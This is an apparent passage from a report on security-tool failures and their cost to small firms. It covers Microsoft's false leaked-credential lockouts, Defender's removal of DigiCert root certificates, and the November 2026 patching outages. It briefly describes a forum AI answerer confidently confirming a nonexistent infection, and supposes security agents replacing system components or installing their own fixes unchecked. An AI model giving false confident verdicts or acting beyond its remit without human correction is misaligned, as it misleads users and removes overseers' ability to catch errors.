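Few customers have the benefit yet. Microsoft's *What's next* gives dates in the last quarter of 2026 for Sophos and for Bitdefender's free antivirus. ESET expects to follow in February 2027 and CrowdStrike in the first quarter of that year, when Microsoft plans a preview of its own Defender. Three other vendors say only the first half of 2027. CrowdStrike describes the platform as a way to "augment" its protection in the kernel, so Falcon will apparently keep a driver there, and a fault in that driver could still crash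 a computer. Leaving the kernel wouldn't prevent false positives either, because a tool in user mode can still block a legitimate program, such as a firm's accounting software.

CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates* covers the general release of quick machine recovery, which lets a computer that repeatedly fails to start go online from its recovery environment and download a repair from Microsoft. In many cases, this could mean that nobody has to visit the computer with its recovery key, if the feature is on and the computer can connect.

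### Who pays

Ilia Kolochenko, a security executive and lawyer, said in the trade magazine Security Management that most security vendors' contracts expressly exclude or cap damages for product failures, so a customer might win in court and collect very little. CrowdStrike's guidance on the outage referred customers to its standard terms, "including limitations of liability".

Delta Air Lines's lawsuit against CrowdStrike is testing how far such limits hold. The airline cancelled about 7,000 flights and, according to the Australian broadcaster 2LT, put the cost at $550 million in lost revenue and extra expenses, less $50 million saved on fuel. Delta accuses CrowdStrike of gross negligence, a failing far more serious than ordinary carelessness and one that courts are often unwilling to let a contract excuse. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, Delta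 complained that CrowdStrike had released the update without even minimal testing or a staged rollout, and had installed it without Delta's knowledge or consent. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed the length of the disruption on the airline's outdated systems and refusal of help.

On 16 May 2025, a Georgia judge allowed much of Delta's case against CrowdStrike to proceed. Jonathan Stempel of Reuters quotes the judge's summary of Delta's central allegation, that testing the update on one computer would have revealed the error. CrowdStrike's account of the fault makes this quite plausible, since one named-pipe event was enough to crash a Windows computer with the affected sensor. Connor Jones of The Register reported that the judge dismissed claims of intentional misrepresentation and fraud by omission. CrowdStrike's lawyer told Jones that, at worst, the company would pay a sum in the "single-digit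 millions", or no more than about 2% of Delta's net loss. By early December 2026, there were no reports of a trial, a settlement or a later ruling on the main claims.

A small firm could hardly bring such a case. Suppose it pays £60 a year for each of 40 computers, and its contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, or £2,400. If the crash costs 40 people a day's work at £150 each, the firm loses £6,000 plus any missed sales. The £2,400 it could recover at most would not pay for much of a lawyer's time. Unless the law gives it some other claim on the vendor, the firm has to bear most of the loss or insure against it.

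In Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026), United says seven insurers paid their shares of its outage losses and an eighth, Homesite, refused to pay $5 million. United is suing Homesite, which argues that third parties have already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. A small firm hoping to rely on insurance would first have to check that its policy covers failures of a supplier's software as well as attacks, and how many hours of disruption must pass before the cover begins. If that waiting period were twelve hours, a British firm whose server crashed at 5:30 a.m. and was working again by 5 p.m. might receive nothing.

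## Microsoft's false alarms of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, Microsoft's sign-in service wrongly reported that many customers' passwords had leaked, and locked people out of their accounts. A year later, Microsoft Defender reported a trojan on healthy Windows computers and removed two certificates that Windows uses to check websites and programs. Both failures looked like attacks, whereas the CrowdStrike crash had looked like a technical fault. Some people reportedly reacted to the 2026 alarm by reinstalling Windows, which was far more disruptive than anything Defender had done.

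### Leaked passwords that had not leaked

Microsoft Entra checks people's identity when they sign in to Microsoft 365, which for many firms includes email, files and Teams meetings. After sign-in, the program on the user's computer keeps a refresh token, a piece of data that lets it renew its access without asking for the password again. Anyone who copied the token might be able to use the account, so Microsoft normally logs metadata about tokens, not the tokens themselves.

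On Friday 18 April 2025, Microsoft discovered that it had been logging the tokens too for a small percentage of users, according to a support statement quoted in Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025). It corrected the logging and invalidated the tokens, which alone would have required users to do little more than sign in again. But the procedure also "inadvertently generated alerts" that the users' credentials might have been compromised. The alerts appeared in Entra ID Protection, which rates the risk that somebody else controls an account. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* reports that Entra then marked the users as high risk. An organisation can have Entra block high-risk users automatically.

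Those blocks worked as intended but relied on false information. The fault was in Microsoft's clean-up procedure, and Microsoft gave no indication in its explanation that a learned model had misjudged anyone's sign-in.

The Office 365 for IT Pros article is a first-hand account by an administrator who was among those locked out. On the morning of Saturday 19 April, Teams could not sign in. The sign-in log recorded the reason as a risk to the account, and the list of risky users attributed that risk to "leaked credentials". The audit log showed that at 05:01 UTC a component called "MACE Credential Revocation", which Entra had added to the organisation's applications about a minute earlier, had changed the date from which the account's refresh tokens were valid. Microsoft's service health page, where customers look for known faults, did not mention the problem.

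Specialists also misread these signs. In the SANS Internet Storm Center's podcast of 21 April, Ulrich (2025) said that Microsoft had apparently launched a feature that locked accounts whose credentials had appeared in recent leaks. According to the French site Wancore, Microsoft had told one customer that the rollout of the new component was to blame. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* also found that customers were getting different explanations. The two explanations may be compatible, since the audit log recorded the kind of token invalidation that Microsoft later described, and Microsoft may have used the new component for the clean-up. Microsoft's statement dated the alerts to 20 April, a day after the log entry, probably by mistake.

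Microsoft confirmed the false alerts and said it had no indication that anyone had used the logged tokens without permission, but it did not say how many accounts were locked. The evidence of scale comes from anonymous Reddit posts. Wancore quotes an MSP that lost access to about a third of its own accounts and assumed the same was happening to its clients. A managed detection and response (MDR) provider reported more than 20,000 notifications overnight, which would take more than 333 hours to read at one minute each. If these posts are accurate, some of the outside specialists a small firm would have called were themselves locked out or overwhelmed.

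Some small firms probably escaped because Microsoft sells the management of risky users as part of a more expensive licence.

### When the only administrator is locked out

An administrator could restore a blocked account by choosing "Confirm User Safe" in Entra, according to BleepingComputer. In a firm with several administrators, a colleague could do this in a minute or two. But if the office manager of a 40-person firm holds the only administrator account and Entra has locked it, the office manager can't open the page with that button. Unlike most wrong remediations, this lockout removes the operator's means of undoing it.

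The administrator at Office 365 for IT Pros got back in through self-service password reset, which works only if the firm has already set it up. Otherwise the office manager would need an MSP with its own access, a spare administrator account kept for emergencies, or an answer from Microsoft support on Easter Saturday. In the meantime, the firm's other employees might also be locked out, and nobody in the firm could help them.

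Some evidence cast doubt on the alarm. Wancore reports that the affected accounts had no suspicious sign-ins and were protected by multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond the password. The accounts also did not appear in Have I Been Pwned, a website for looking up leaked credentials. A recent leak that only Microsoft knew about was still possible. The administrator suspected a false positive but changed the password anyway, which was sensible because the change takes a few minutes and does no harm if the old password was safe.

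### What a root certificate does

The 2026 alarm involved certificates. A certificate is a file in which a certificate authority, a company such as DigiCert, vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website or software publisher. When a computer connects to a bank, the bank's server sends its certificate. That certificate is backed by another, and so on up to a root certificate, which belongs to the authority itself. No other certificate backs the root, so Windows trusts it because it is on a list stored on the computer.

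If the root disappears from that list, Windows has no basis for trusting any certificate that depends on it, even though the bank's certificate hasn't changed. A browser may warn that a genuine website is unsafe, a program may refuse to connect to an online service, and Windows may no longer recognise the publisher of a legitimate program. Patch Day Alert's *Cerdigent was a false positive. Check what Defender actually removed* explains that these problems may take days to appear, because Windows stores certificate chains it has already checked. An operator might not connect a failed payment on Thursday with the previous Sunday's trojan alert.

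Malware can also add its own root certificate to this list to make a fake banking site look genuine. Security tools therefore have good reason to monitor changes to the list, and someone who knows this will find an alert about a root certificate more frightening than one about an ordinary file.

### The Cerdigent detection and its correction

Defender began flagging two root certificates, DigiCert Assured ID Root CA and DigiCert Trusted Root G4, as Trojan:Win32/Cerdigent.A!dha. Both are on nearly all Windows systems, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). *'Cerdigent' high-severity malware was detected* (Hussain, 2026), a question on Microsoft's support forum, includes a log showing that Defender had deleted both certificates from the Windows registry and recorded the deletion as a successful quarantine.

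The sources disagree about when this started. ThreatLocker's *DigiCert compromise precedes widespread Microsoft Defender false positives* traces it to an update of 30 April 2026. VPNCentral's *Microsoft Defender false positive flags DigiCert root certificates as malware* reports that Microsoft's threat page gives the same date for the detection. Airlock Digital's *When Certificate Trust Fails* attributes it to two updates of 3 May. Both could be right if Microsoft added the Cerdigent detection on 30 April and a later version began to match the root certificates. Most of the reports date from Sunday 3 May. Patch Day Alert cites a security researcher, Florian Roth, who put the release of the faulty update at about 04:00 UTC that day.

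By 15:14 UTC a volunteer on Microsoft's forum had reported that a new update, 1.449.430.0, fixed the problem. The fault had therefore lasted about 11 hours for most customers, though it may have lasted three days for some. Many office computers were presumably off that Sunday. One user whose PCs had been off reported in the forum thread *Windows Defender Threat Detected* that the certificates had never moved.

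Repair was far easier than after the Webroot incident. In a statement quoted by ThreatLocker, Microsoft told BleepingComputer that customers needed only the new update. Hanspal (2026) wrote for DigiCert, in *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*, that removed certificates should return automatically, and PiunikaWeb reported that users had seen this happen. Administrators who restricted updates had to check by hand that the certificates had been restored, according to Notebookcheck's *Microsoft Defender flags DigiCert certificates as malware*.

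The instructions still confused some people. On 8 May, five days after the fix, triptotokyo-5840 (2026) wrote in *Trojan:Win32/Cerdigent.A!dha* that the alert was still appearing. A helper had written "Update your definitions/signature", but this user did not know what those words meant. Windows calls these "security intelligence" and reported that they were up to date. The alert may have been only an old entry in the history, but nobody in the thread explained that.

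Hanspal wrote that Microsoft had confirmed an error in its detection logic. The fault was therefore a bad content update, and neither company mentioned a machine-learning model. Airlock Digital reported that Microsoft had promised preliminary and final reports on the incident, but neither report seems to be public.

The false alarms, the removals and the correction are well established, but the evidence that they disrupted work is much weaker. ThreatLocker says the removals heavily affected secure connections and software checks, and Notebookcheck says some administrators spent hours diagnosing failures. Neither names an affected organisation or gives a count. One user in the forum thread *Anyone else getting this on defender scan?* (2026) had both certificates in quarantine and reported no problems that day. Windows stores the results of earlier checks, which may have prevented many failures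 before the certificates were restored.

### The real breach at DigiCert

The alarm was more plausible because attackers had broken into DigiCert a month earlier. On 2 April, an attacker posing as a customer contacted DigiCert's support team by chat and sent a ZIP file disguised as a screenshot. SANS reports that the company's defences blocked four attempts and that the fifth infected a support analyst's machine. The attacker then reached the internal support portal and obtained codes for approved orders of code-signing certificates. These certificates identify a program's publisher, so the attacker could use the codes to generate certificates in the names of real companies and make malware look like their software.

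DigiCert revoked 60 certificates between 14 and 17 April, according to its incident report, quoted in Neowin's *Microsoft Defender flagging "Cerdigent" trojan malware on Windows 11, Server PCs worldwide*. The company linked 27 of them to the attacker and revoked the other 33 as a precaution. Some had been used to sign Zhong Stealer, a program that steals information.

Microsoft told BleepingComputer that it had added the Cerdigent detections in response to reports of these compromised certificates. The stolen certificates identified particular software publishers, but Defender removed DigiCert's own root certificates, which the attacker had not compromised. Distrusting a root because of a few dozen bad certificates would also have meant distrusting every legitimate certificate that depended on it.

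Anyone who searched for "DigiCert" on 3 May could find reports of a real malware attack. On Microsoft's forum, one user linked to DigiCert's incident report and wrote that Microsoft was removing root certificates "that are being exploited". This answer was wrong, but at least ten readers marked it as helpful. The incident report was reliable but concerned different certificates, and readers who did not know how a root certificate differs from a code-signing certificate were unlikely to notice.

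### Reinstalling Windows over a false alarm

Some users reinstalled Windows because they took the alert as proof of infection. SC Media's *Microsoft Defender false positives trigger DigiCert certificate alerts* repeats this from BleepingComputer, and Notebookcheck also reports it, but neither says how many users did. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Flags DigiCert Certificates as Malware*, reports that some organisations rebuilt whole systems, but names none and gives no source. In the forum thread *Anyone else getting this on defender scan?*, one user describes being about to wipe the computer before finding a Reddit thread about the same alarm.

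Reinstalling Windows in response to this alert would be an error of commission, because the user would be accepting a wrong verdict from an automated tool. It would also go beyond the tool's advice, since Defender had reported a successful quarantine. Microsoft could restore the certificates on millions of computers with an update, but not the files erased during a reinstallation.

Whether the error was avoidable depends on the hour. The forum posts show how soon evidence against the alarm became available.

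| Time on 3 May (UTC) | Evidence | What an operator needed |
|---|---|---|
| 11:33 | A forum user reported that many people were getting the alarm | A web search for the threat's name |
| 12:14 | A home user reported a clean scan from another vendor's product | A second security product |
| 12:38 | A forum user matched a removed certificate to DigiCert's published list | The certificate's thumbprint, a 40-character code calculated from its contents |
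| 15:14 | A forum volunteer named the update that ended the alarm | The "Check for updates" button |
| 16:11 | Microsoft notified business customers | Access to Microsoft's administration pages |

In the 11:33 post, *Trojan:Win32/Cerdigent.A!dha*, Sandlund (2026) asked whether the alarm was false. Many simultaneous reports are by themselves weak evidence of a false alarm, because a real outbreak would produce them too. A clean scan from another product is also inconclusive. まつ (2026) had run a full scan with a Trend Micro product and still asked, in *ウイルス感染* ("Virus infection"), whether the computer was infected.

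The thumbprint was the best evidence that Defender had removed DigiCert's genuine root certificate, because it matched the one DigiCert publishes. A fake certificate can carry DigiCert's name, but its thumbprint would differ. A forum user posted this evidence 44 minutes after Hussain's question. An office manager could have compared the two thumbprints, but probably would not have known to do so.

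Microsoft's forum also supplied misleading automated advice. A language model answered Hussain within 20 seconds, stating that Defender had, as expected, removed a trojan and cleaned up malicious certificates. In fact, there was no infection, and a faulty rule had triggered the alert. In Sandlund's thread, the AI answer recommended treating a file as malicious unless it was known and explicitly trusted. On 5 May, two days after the fix, Hollar (2026) asked the forum whether the alarm was false and received AI advice to keep the item in quarantine and treat it as potentially malicious. An operator who sought a second opinion from such an answer would have seen Defender's verdict repeated in more detail.

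The answer to Hussain did less harm than it might have because it also said that the computer needed no further action. Someone who believed the false story and did nothing would have got the certificates back with the next update.

An operator who saw the alert at 05:00 UTC had almost none of this evidence, so reinstalling was an understandable response. Suppose reinstalling one computer costs a firm £600 in technician time and lost work, and leaving a real trojan in place costs £20,000. If those are the only two choices, reinstalling is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real infection exceeds 3%.

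But the operator could have disconnected the computer and looked for news on a phone. If half a day without the computer costs £100, the chance of a real infection is 10% and the operator can find out by the afternoon, waiting costs £160 on average (£100 plus a tenth of £600). Reinstalling immediately costs £600 whether or not the alarm is real. If the same alarm appeared on all 40 of a firm's computers, reinstalling them immediately would cost £24,000. Once Microsoft had corrected the detection, the operator would have had to reconnect the computers to receive the update.

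Reinstalling Windows early could also have made things worse. The fresh copy would have included both root certificates, and if it downloaded the faulty update, Defender would have flagged them again. This would have looked to the owner like a trojan that could survive a complete wipe of the disk.

In *Anyone else getting this on defender scan?*, one user asked whether to restore the certificates from quarantine, and another had already restored them on two computers. This was safe for these certificates, but a non-specialist who learned from it to restore any quarantined root certificate could one day restore an attacker's. It was safer to install the corrected update and let Windows put the genuine certificates back.

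### Speed as a defence

Microsoft was responding to a real danger in both cases, and it corrected its mistakes quickly. It could argue that a missed attack would have harmed customers more than a day of false alarms did.

For the Entra incident, that argument justifies invalidating the tokens but not raising the alerts. Someone might have stolen the tokens from the logs, but they were useless once Microsoft invalidated them. Microsoft had logged tokens, not passwords, so blocking users and telling them their credentials had leaked added hardly any protection.

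The argument is stronger for Cerdigent, because criminals were signing malware with the stolen certificates. Airlock Digital found 39 files on VirusTotal signed with those certificates. At least 33 vendors' products detected nine of the ten files it lists. This suggests that many customers had other protection by the time Airlock looked, though perhaps not when the malware first appeared.

However, the need for speed does not explain the mistake very well. DigiCert revoked the last of the certificates on 17 April, 13 days before the earliest date given for the Defender detection. Microsoft may not have learned about the certificates until later. Even so, the two roots are on nearly every Windows computer, so a short trial on one ordinary PC would probably have revealed the error. An hour's delay would have added little to a gap of almost two weeks.

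The DigiCert breach shows the harm a missed attack can do. According to SecurityWeek, the company found one infected machine on 3 April and the second only on 14 April. Hackread's *Hackers Trick DigiCert Into Issuing Certificates Used to Sign Malware* reports that CrowdStrike's Falcon was missing or only partly configured on the affected systems. The attacker used that gap to obtain certificates in other companies' names. An operator who switched Defender off after the Cerdigent alarm would have left a similar gap to avoid a fault that Microsoft had already corrected.

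## The outages of November 2026 and the rush to patch

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft 365, American air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and an internal network of the US National Security Agency suffered outages. A senator's office and some officials blamed part of the disruption on security patches, which are updates that close a weakness before attackers can use it. AI models had begun finding weaknesses faster than organisations could test the fixes. The affected organisations were large and had experts, but a small firm that installs patches automatically runs a similar risk every month, usually without a spare machine to test them on first.

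### What each organisation blamed

| Date | What failed | Cause given | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365, including email and Teams | A dormant defect that made servers fail under load | An update |
| 13 November | US air traffic control | A badly installed router on a flawed fibre-optic line | Equipment, and probably a person |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase's transactions | A software bug | Unclear |
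| 17 November | The NSA's classified internal network | Scheduled maintenance, later narrowed to patching | An update |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | An internal update | An update |

Microsoft gave the fullest account. In its final report of 20 November, it traced the failure to a Windows defect on the gateway servers that connect customers to Exchange Online, its email service (Microsoft, 2026). Standard copies of Windows did not have the defect. At the time, some of the servers were out of use for maintenance, Teams traffic had moved onto the rest, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft said its servers would normally have coped with all three at once, but the defect made them stop responding.

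The defect had arrived with a software fix for the gateways, and Microsoft saw no ill effects for more than three months after the rollout began, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026). As with the CrowdStrike crash, months of trouble-free use were little evidence that the software was safe. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the outage hit 74 countries.

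365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) dates the disruption from 16:20 UTC on Thursday to 16:10 UTC on Friday, which covers nearly all of Friday's working day in Britain. Microsoft's list of affected services includes Defender and Intune, which many firms use to manage their computers. An office manager might have lost email and the page that shows security alerts on the same morning, though the antivirus on each computer presumably kept working.

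Bryan Bedford, head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told a House committee on 1 December that technicians had tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October, according to Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). When they returned on 13 November, the router still would not configure properly because of a flaw in the fibre line, but a technician "ultimately forced it through". Messages from a backup copper line then flooded the network, and radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights. AFP's *How a router installation in rural Arkansas* reports that 16,000 flights were cancelled.

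The night before, L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the network, had instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. It said it had done similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic. Both accounts may be right, since an incompatibility could stay hidden until someone forces a router onto a faulty line. But another router, installed in Texas a few weeks earlier, had also malfunctioned, so the technician in Arkansas was probably not the only cause. Neither account involves a security patch or an AI model.

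JPMorgan Chase described its failure as an isolated bug that affected its internal systems and delayed transactions. A Chase spokesperson quoted in *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks* (Veiga, 2026) said that other banks slowed only in transactions with Chase.

The NSA was equally brief, and attributed the outage of its classified communications network to "scheduled routine maintenance" (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages* (Price and Claman, 2026) reports that Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, blamed patches meant to fix a security flaw in PHP, software that runs websites. The two explanations are compatible, since patching is a common kind of maintenance. The network appeared to be working again by 20 November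 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*).

### How good the evidence against the patches is

The claim that AI was indirectly involved comes mainly from Congress. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, linked the NSA and bank outages to botched patches for flaws that AI had found. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a similar story in The Washington Sun, based on three anonymous sources who said that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress the same thing. A congressional official told the newspaper that organisations were pushing through more patches at once "than the system was designed for", a remark also reported in *Banks and the NSA Admit That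 Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026).

These may not be independent confirmations. Warner's staff and the newspaper's sources could have been describing the same private conversations.

The claim also fits the NSA better than the banks. Clayton confirmed on the record that patching had caused the NSA's outage, whereas Chase said publicly that its problem was related only to a bug. That doesn't rule out a patch, since a patch can introduce a bug, but nobody has publicly identified one. Forlini also lists outages at Bank of America and Wells Fargo. If Chase's spokesperson was right, at least some of the "banking outages" were effects of the same technical fault at one bank.

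Clayton told the House Homeland Security Committee on 18 November that the failures were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes", according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). Matishak (2026), in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*, reports that Clayton expected more patching as computing power and software improved, and that he said mixing old and new equipment on a network made upgrades difficult. The FBI's deputy director testified that none of the incidents showed any sign of malicious activity.

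But the administration had made itself harder to believe. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had said on television that AI might have caused the halt to flights, then told the committee he was 98% confident that foreign adversaries had not caused the outages.

Some experts found the official account plausible. Arun Sundararajan of New York University told ABC News that detection had improved dramatically but correction had not sped up to match. His colleague Vasant Dhar was less satisfied, saying that "no one has fully explained anything". That was a little unfair to Microsoft, which had published its final report four days earlier, but it was fair about the banks and the NSA. The evidence is weakest for the outages that people blame most directly on rushed patches for flaws found by AI. Microsoft's and the FAA's outages have the most detailed explanations, and neither explanation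 includes such a patch.

### Finding flaws faster than testing fixes

The mechanism is still credible, whatever happened at Chase. An AI model reads a program's code and reports a weakness. Someone then has to write a fix, test it with the software that depends on the program, and install it. If only the first step speeds up, work builds up at the others.

Stanciuc cites a Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America disclosed that it had 3,000 of its own staff and 1,000 hired contractors patching flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model, according to a CNBC report that Forlini cites.

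Suppose a company's testers have 400 hours a week and need ten hours to test a fix properly, so they can test 40 fixes a week. If 60 arrive each week, the company will have 200 untested fixes after ten weeks, each for a known flaw that is still in its systems. It can avoid the backlog by cutting the testing time to six hours and 40 minutes per fix, but the testers will then miss more faults. Hiring more testers helps only if they know the company's systems. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully, because there are so many and attackers can exploit the known flaws.

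Human approval may not catch the remaining faults. Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". For example, a fix might make a web server reject the badly formed requests that attackers had been using to break in, but a 12-year-old stock-control program might send requests in the same bad form. The approver reads that the flaw is critical and that a fix is ready, and has no reason to think of the stock-control program. In the earlier comparison of acting and asking, the value of asking depended on how many mistakes the approver stopped, and even an expert will stop few of them without a list of what depends on the patched software.

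Shah calls this "a failure of implementation". Jeff Collins, chief executive of the IT platform company WanAware, told Forlini that testing was stuck at human speed while AI found flaws at machine speed. On this view the outages were avoidable, and organisations should improve their testing and their records of what depends on what before they install fixes at this rate. Both men may be right, though they run technology companies that might gain if organisations spent more on these improvements.

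Steinhauer instead sees the rush to patch as a necessary phase. He expects the number of discovered flaws to peak and then fall as organisations repair the underlying problems. He compares patching to closing a cracked bridge, which disrupts traffic but is much better than a collapse.

The comparison with bridge repair justifies the patching but not the way it was done. A highways department usually chooses when to close a bridge, warns drivers and signs a diversion, whereas the outage that cut the NSA's staff off from their network seems to have been unplanned. Mullin's proposal that companies should tell customers about big upgrades in advance would make patching more like bridge repair. Steinhauer's peak is only a hope, as he says himself, because new software brings new flaws. The two views are compatible for now, since organisations may have no choice about patching quickly and still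 be doing it badly.

### A small firm without a test machine

Unlike Bank of America, a 40-person firm hardly ever writes its own patches or maintains decades of interconnected systems. It mostly runs standard software that the vendor has tested and millions of others use, so someone else will probably encounter a common fault first. The November outages are therefore weak evidence against automatic updates in small firms.

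As with false positives, the firm is at greater risk if it depends on a rare program, because the vendor has probably not tested the patch with it. If the patch breaks that program overnight, the staff will find out at opening time, and perhaps nobody in the building will know how to remove the update.

A firm can get part of the benefit of a test machine by letting one ordinary PC that runs the accounting program install patches at once and setting the other 39 to wait a day. If the program fails on the first PC, the bookkeeper can move to another desk while someone pauses the updates. This arrangement would not have revealed a fault like Microsoft's, which appeared only when busy servers ran short of capacity. It would also be useless if nobody opened the accounting program that day.

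Neither choice would have protected a small firm from the November outages, because they happened on other organisations' systems, where customers had no control over patching. A firm could prepare only by not relying on those systems at the last minute, for example by sending its payroll to the bank a day early and keeping clients' phone numbers somewhere other than email.

### Patch now or wait three days

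For patches that a firm does control, waiting lets other people find the faults but leaves the weakness open for longer. *b* is the chance that a patch is bad, *C_B* is the cost if the firm installs a bad one, and *a* is the share of that cost that waiting avoids. *q* is the daily chance of an intrusion through the unpatched weakness, *C_I* is the cost of an intrusion, and *n* is the number of days the firm waits. Waiting is cheaper when:

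*b*·*a*·*C_B* > *n*·*q*·*C_I*

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a patch is bad, that a bad patch would cost the firm $10,000, and that waiting three days would avoid 80% of such losses. Waiting then saves $80 on average (0.01 × 0.8 × $10,000). If the daily chance of an intrusion is 0.01% and an intrusion costs $200,000, three days of exposure cost $60 on average (3 × 0.0001 × $200,000), so waiting saves a net $20.

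Waiting loses this advantage if the daily chance of a break-in rises to about 0.013%, or one in 7,500, which no office manager could tell apart from one in 10,000. If attackers become three times as likely to get in, exposure costs $180 and waiting is the worse choice by $100.

Three days may also not be the best delay. If a patch breaks something obvious, many people will probably notice on the first day, so the first day of waiting avoids more of the loss than the third. The table is based on the assumption that waiting one day avoids 50% of the loss, two days 70% and three days 80%.

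| Delay | Saved by avoiding bad patches | Net gain at a 0.01% daily chance of intrusion | Net gain at 0.03% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $50 | $30 | –$10 |
| 2 days | $70 | $30 | –$50 |
| 3 days | $80 | $20 | –$100 |

At the lower risk, waiting one day is slightly better than waiting three. At the higher risk, the firm should patch immediately, but a one-day delay costs it only $10 on average, compared with $100 for three days. An operator who doesn't know which column applies could reasonably choose one day or none.

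The share that waiting avoids, *a*, is the least certain of these figures. A three-day delay does nothing if the fault takes three months to appear, as Microsoft's did. It also fails if the vendor neither withdraws nor corrects a bad patch and nobody at the firm hears about the fault, because the firm's computers will then install the patch on the fourth day. If every customer waited three days, they would all discover the fault together on day four, a problem that vendors' staged rollouts avoid.

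The right delay varies between machines. If a bad patch on the main server would cost $50,000, waiting three days saves $400 and is still worthwhile even at the higher intrusion risk. A firewall is a better machine to patch immediately because attackers can reach it directly from the internet, although a bad patch there could cut off the whole office.

### How soon attackers use a flaw

The daily chance of intrusion has probably risen. McAfee (2026), in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*, quotes Nicole Perlroth, a former New York Times cybersecurity reporter, who wrote on X that the mean time to exploit a flaw had fallen to minus seven days and that AI had tripled the pace at which people find flaws. Analysts usually count this time from the day a flaw becomes public or its patch comes out, so a negative mean implies that attackers often exploit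 flaws before then. Perlroth's post is a second-hand source for the seven-day figure, and such averages depend heavily on which flaws the analysts include.

Even an accurate mean of minus seven days would not show that a short delay in patching is always too long. If attackers first exploited three of ten flaws 40 days before the patch and the other seven a week after it, the mean would be –7.1 days, yet a firm that waited three days would still have patched seven of the ten in time. Such averages also exclude flaws that nobody exploits.

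For the other three flaws, the attack was already under way when the patch came out. This suggests installing a patch at once if the vendor reports that attackers are using the flaw, and otherwise waiting a day or more. Suppose the daily chance of intrusion is 0.1% for one patch in ten and 0.01% for the rest. A firm that can't tell them apart faces an average of 0.019% a day, so waiting three days costs $114 to save $80, and it does better to patch everything immediately. A firm that can tell them apart installs the urgent tenth at once and waits three days on the others, gaining $20 on each of those, or $18 per patch on average.

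Spending an hour of the office manager's time on this decision each month would probably cost more than that. With these figures, a small firm does about as well by installing everything automatically as by studying each patch. An MSP that makes the same decision for 200 clients could easily justify the hour. A firm may not be able to take an urgent Windows fix without a doubtful one anyway, because Microsoft bundles each month's fixes into one package.

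### Patches written by AI

Forlini, relaying The Washington Sun's report, uses the phrase "AI-driven patches", which could mean patches that AI wrote or patches for flaws that AI found. Warner's office and the newspaper's sources described the second. Nobody has shown that an AI wrote the patch that brought down the NSA's network, so the outage should not be treated as evidence about the quality of AI-written code.

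The November explanations also don't include a failure rate for AI-written patches. A useful rate would compare the share of released AI-written patches that broke working software with the share for human-written patches to similar flaws. The share that pass a vendor's tests is a poor substitute, because tests can confirm only that a patch closes the hole and doesn't break anything the developers thought to check. The imaginary stock-control program failed because it relied on something no one had tested.

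The number of patches matters as well as their quality. Suppose each fix has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking something a firm needs. With 170 independent fixes a month, the firm has a 1.7% chance of at least one breakage that month. With 1,400, the chance is 13%. To keep the monthly risk at 1.7%, the chance of each fix breaking something would have to fall to about an eighth of what it was. The real increase in risk is smaller for a small firm, because many of Microsoft's fixes are for products the firm does not use.

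AI-written patches could be the better choice even if they failed more often. Suppose an AI writes a patch in one day and people need ten, but the AI's patch has a 2% chance of being bad and theirs has a 1% chance. At $10,000 per bad patch, the AI's version costs $100 more on average. It also fixes the flaw nine days earlier, which saves $180 if the daily chance of a $200,000 intrusion is 0.01%. If hardly any attackers know about the flaw yet and the daily chance is a tenth of that, the nine days are worth only $18 and the slower patch is better. The vendor has to make that judgement before release, with little idea of who else has found the flaw. If an AI agent also installs its own fix, people may have no later chance to correct the judgement.

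## AI agents that investigate and repair on their own

A security agent is an AI agent that investigates alerts and, if its vendor allows it, responds to them. The tools in the earlier cases applied rules, models and settings that people had prepared before the alert arrived. In a security agent, a language model chooses the sequence of searches during the investigation. It reads the alert and requests a search, for example of the sign-in log, then uses the result to choose the next search, and continues until it produces an explanation and a decision.

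After the firm's security tool quarantined the accounting program at 2:14 a.m., an agent could have checked whether the other 39 computers had received the same file, whether it carried the accounting company's digital signature and whether that company had announced an update. If all three were true, the agent could have restored the program before the office manager arrived. But an agent free to choose its own repairs might instead have blamed an old Windows component and replaced it on the payroll server. Although a vendor can test a new detection rule on harmless files before release, it can't test every sequence of actions an agent might take.

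### One suspicious sign-in

Blackpoint Cyber, an American company that sells security monitoring through managed service providers, released a security agent for Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts on 8 July 2026. The company includes the agent in every tier of its identity service at no extra cost (Blackpoint Cyber, 2026), so a small firm may have it without having chosen it.

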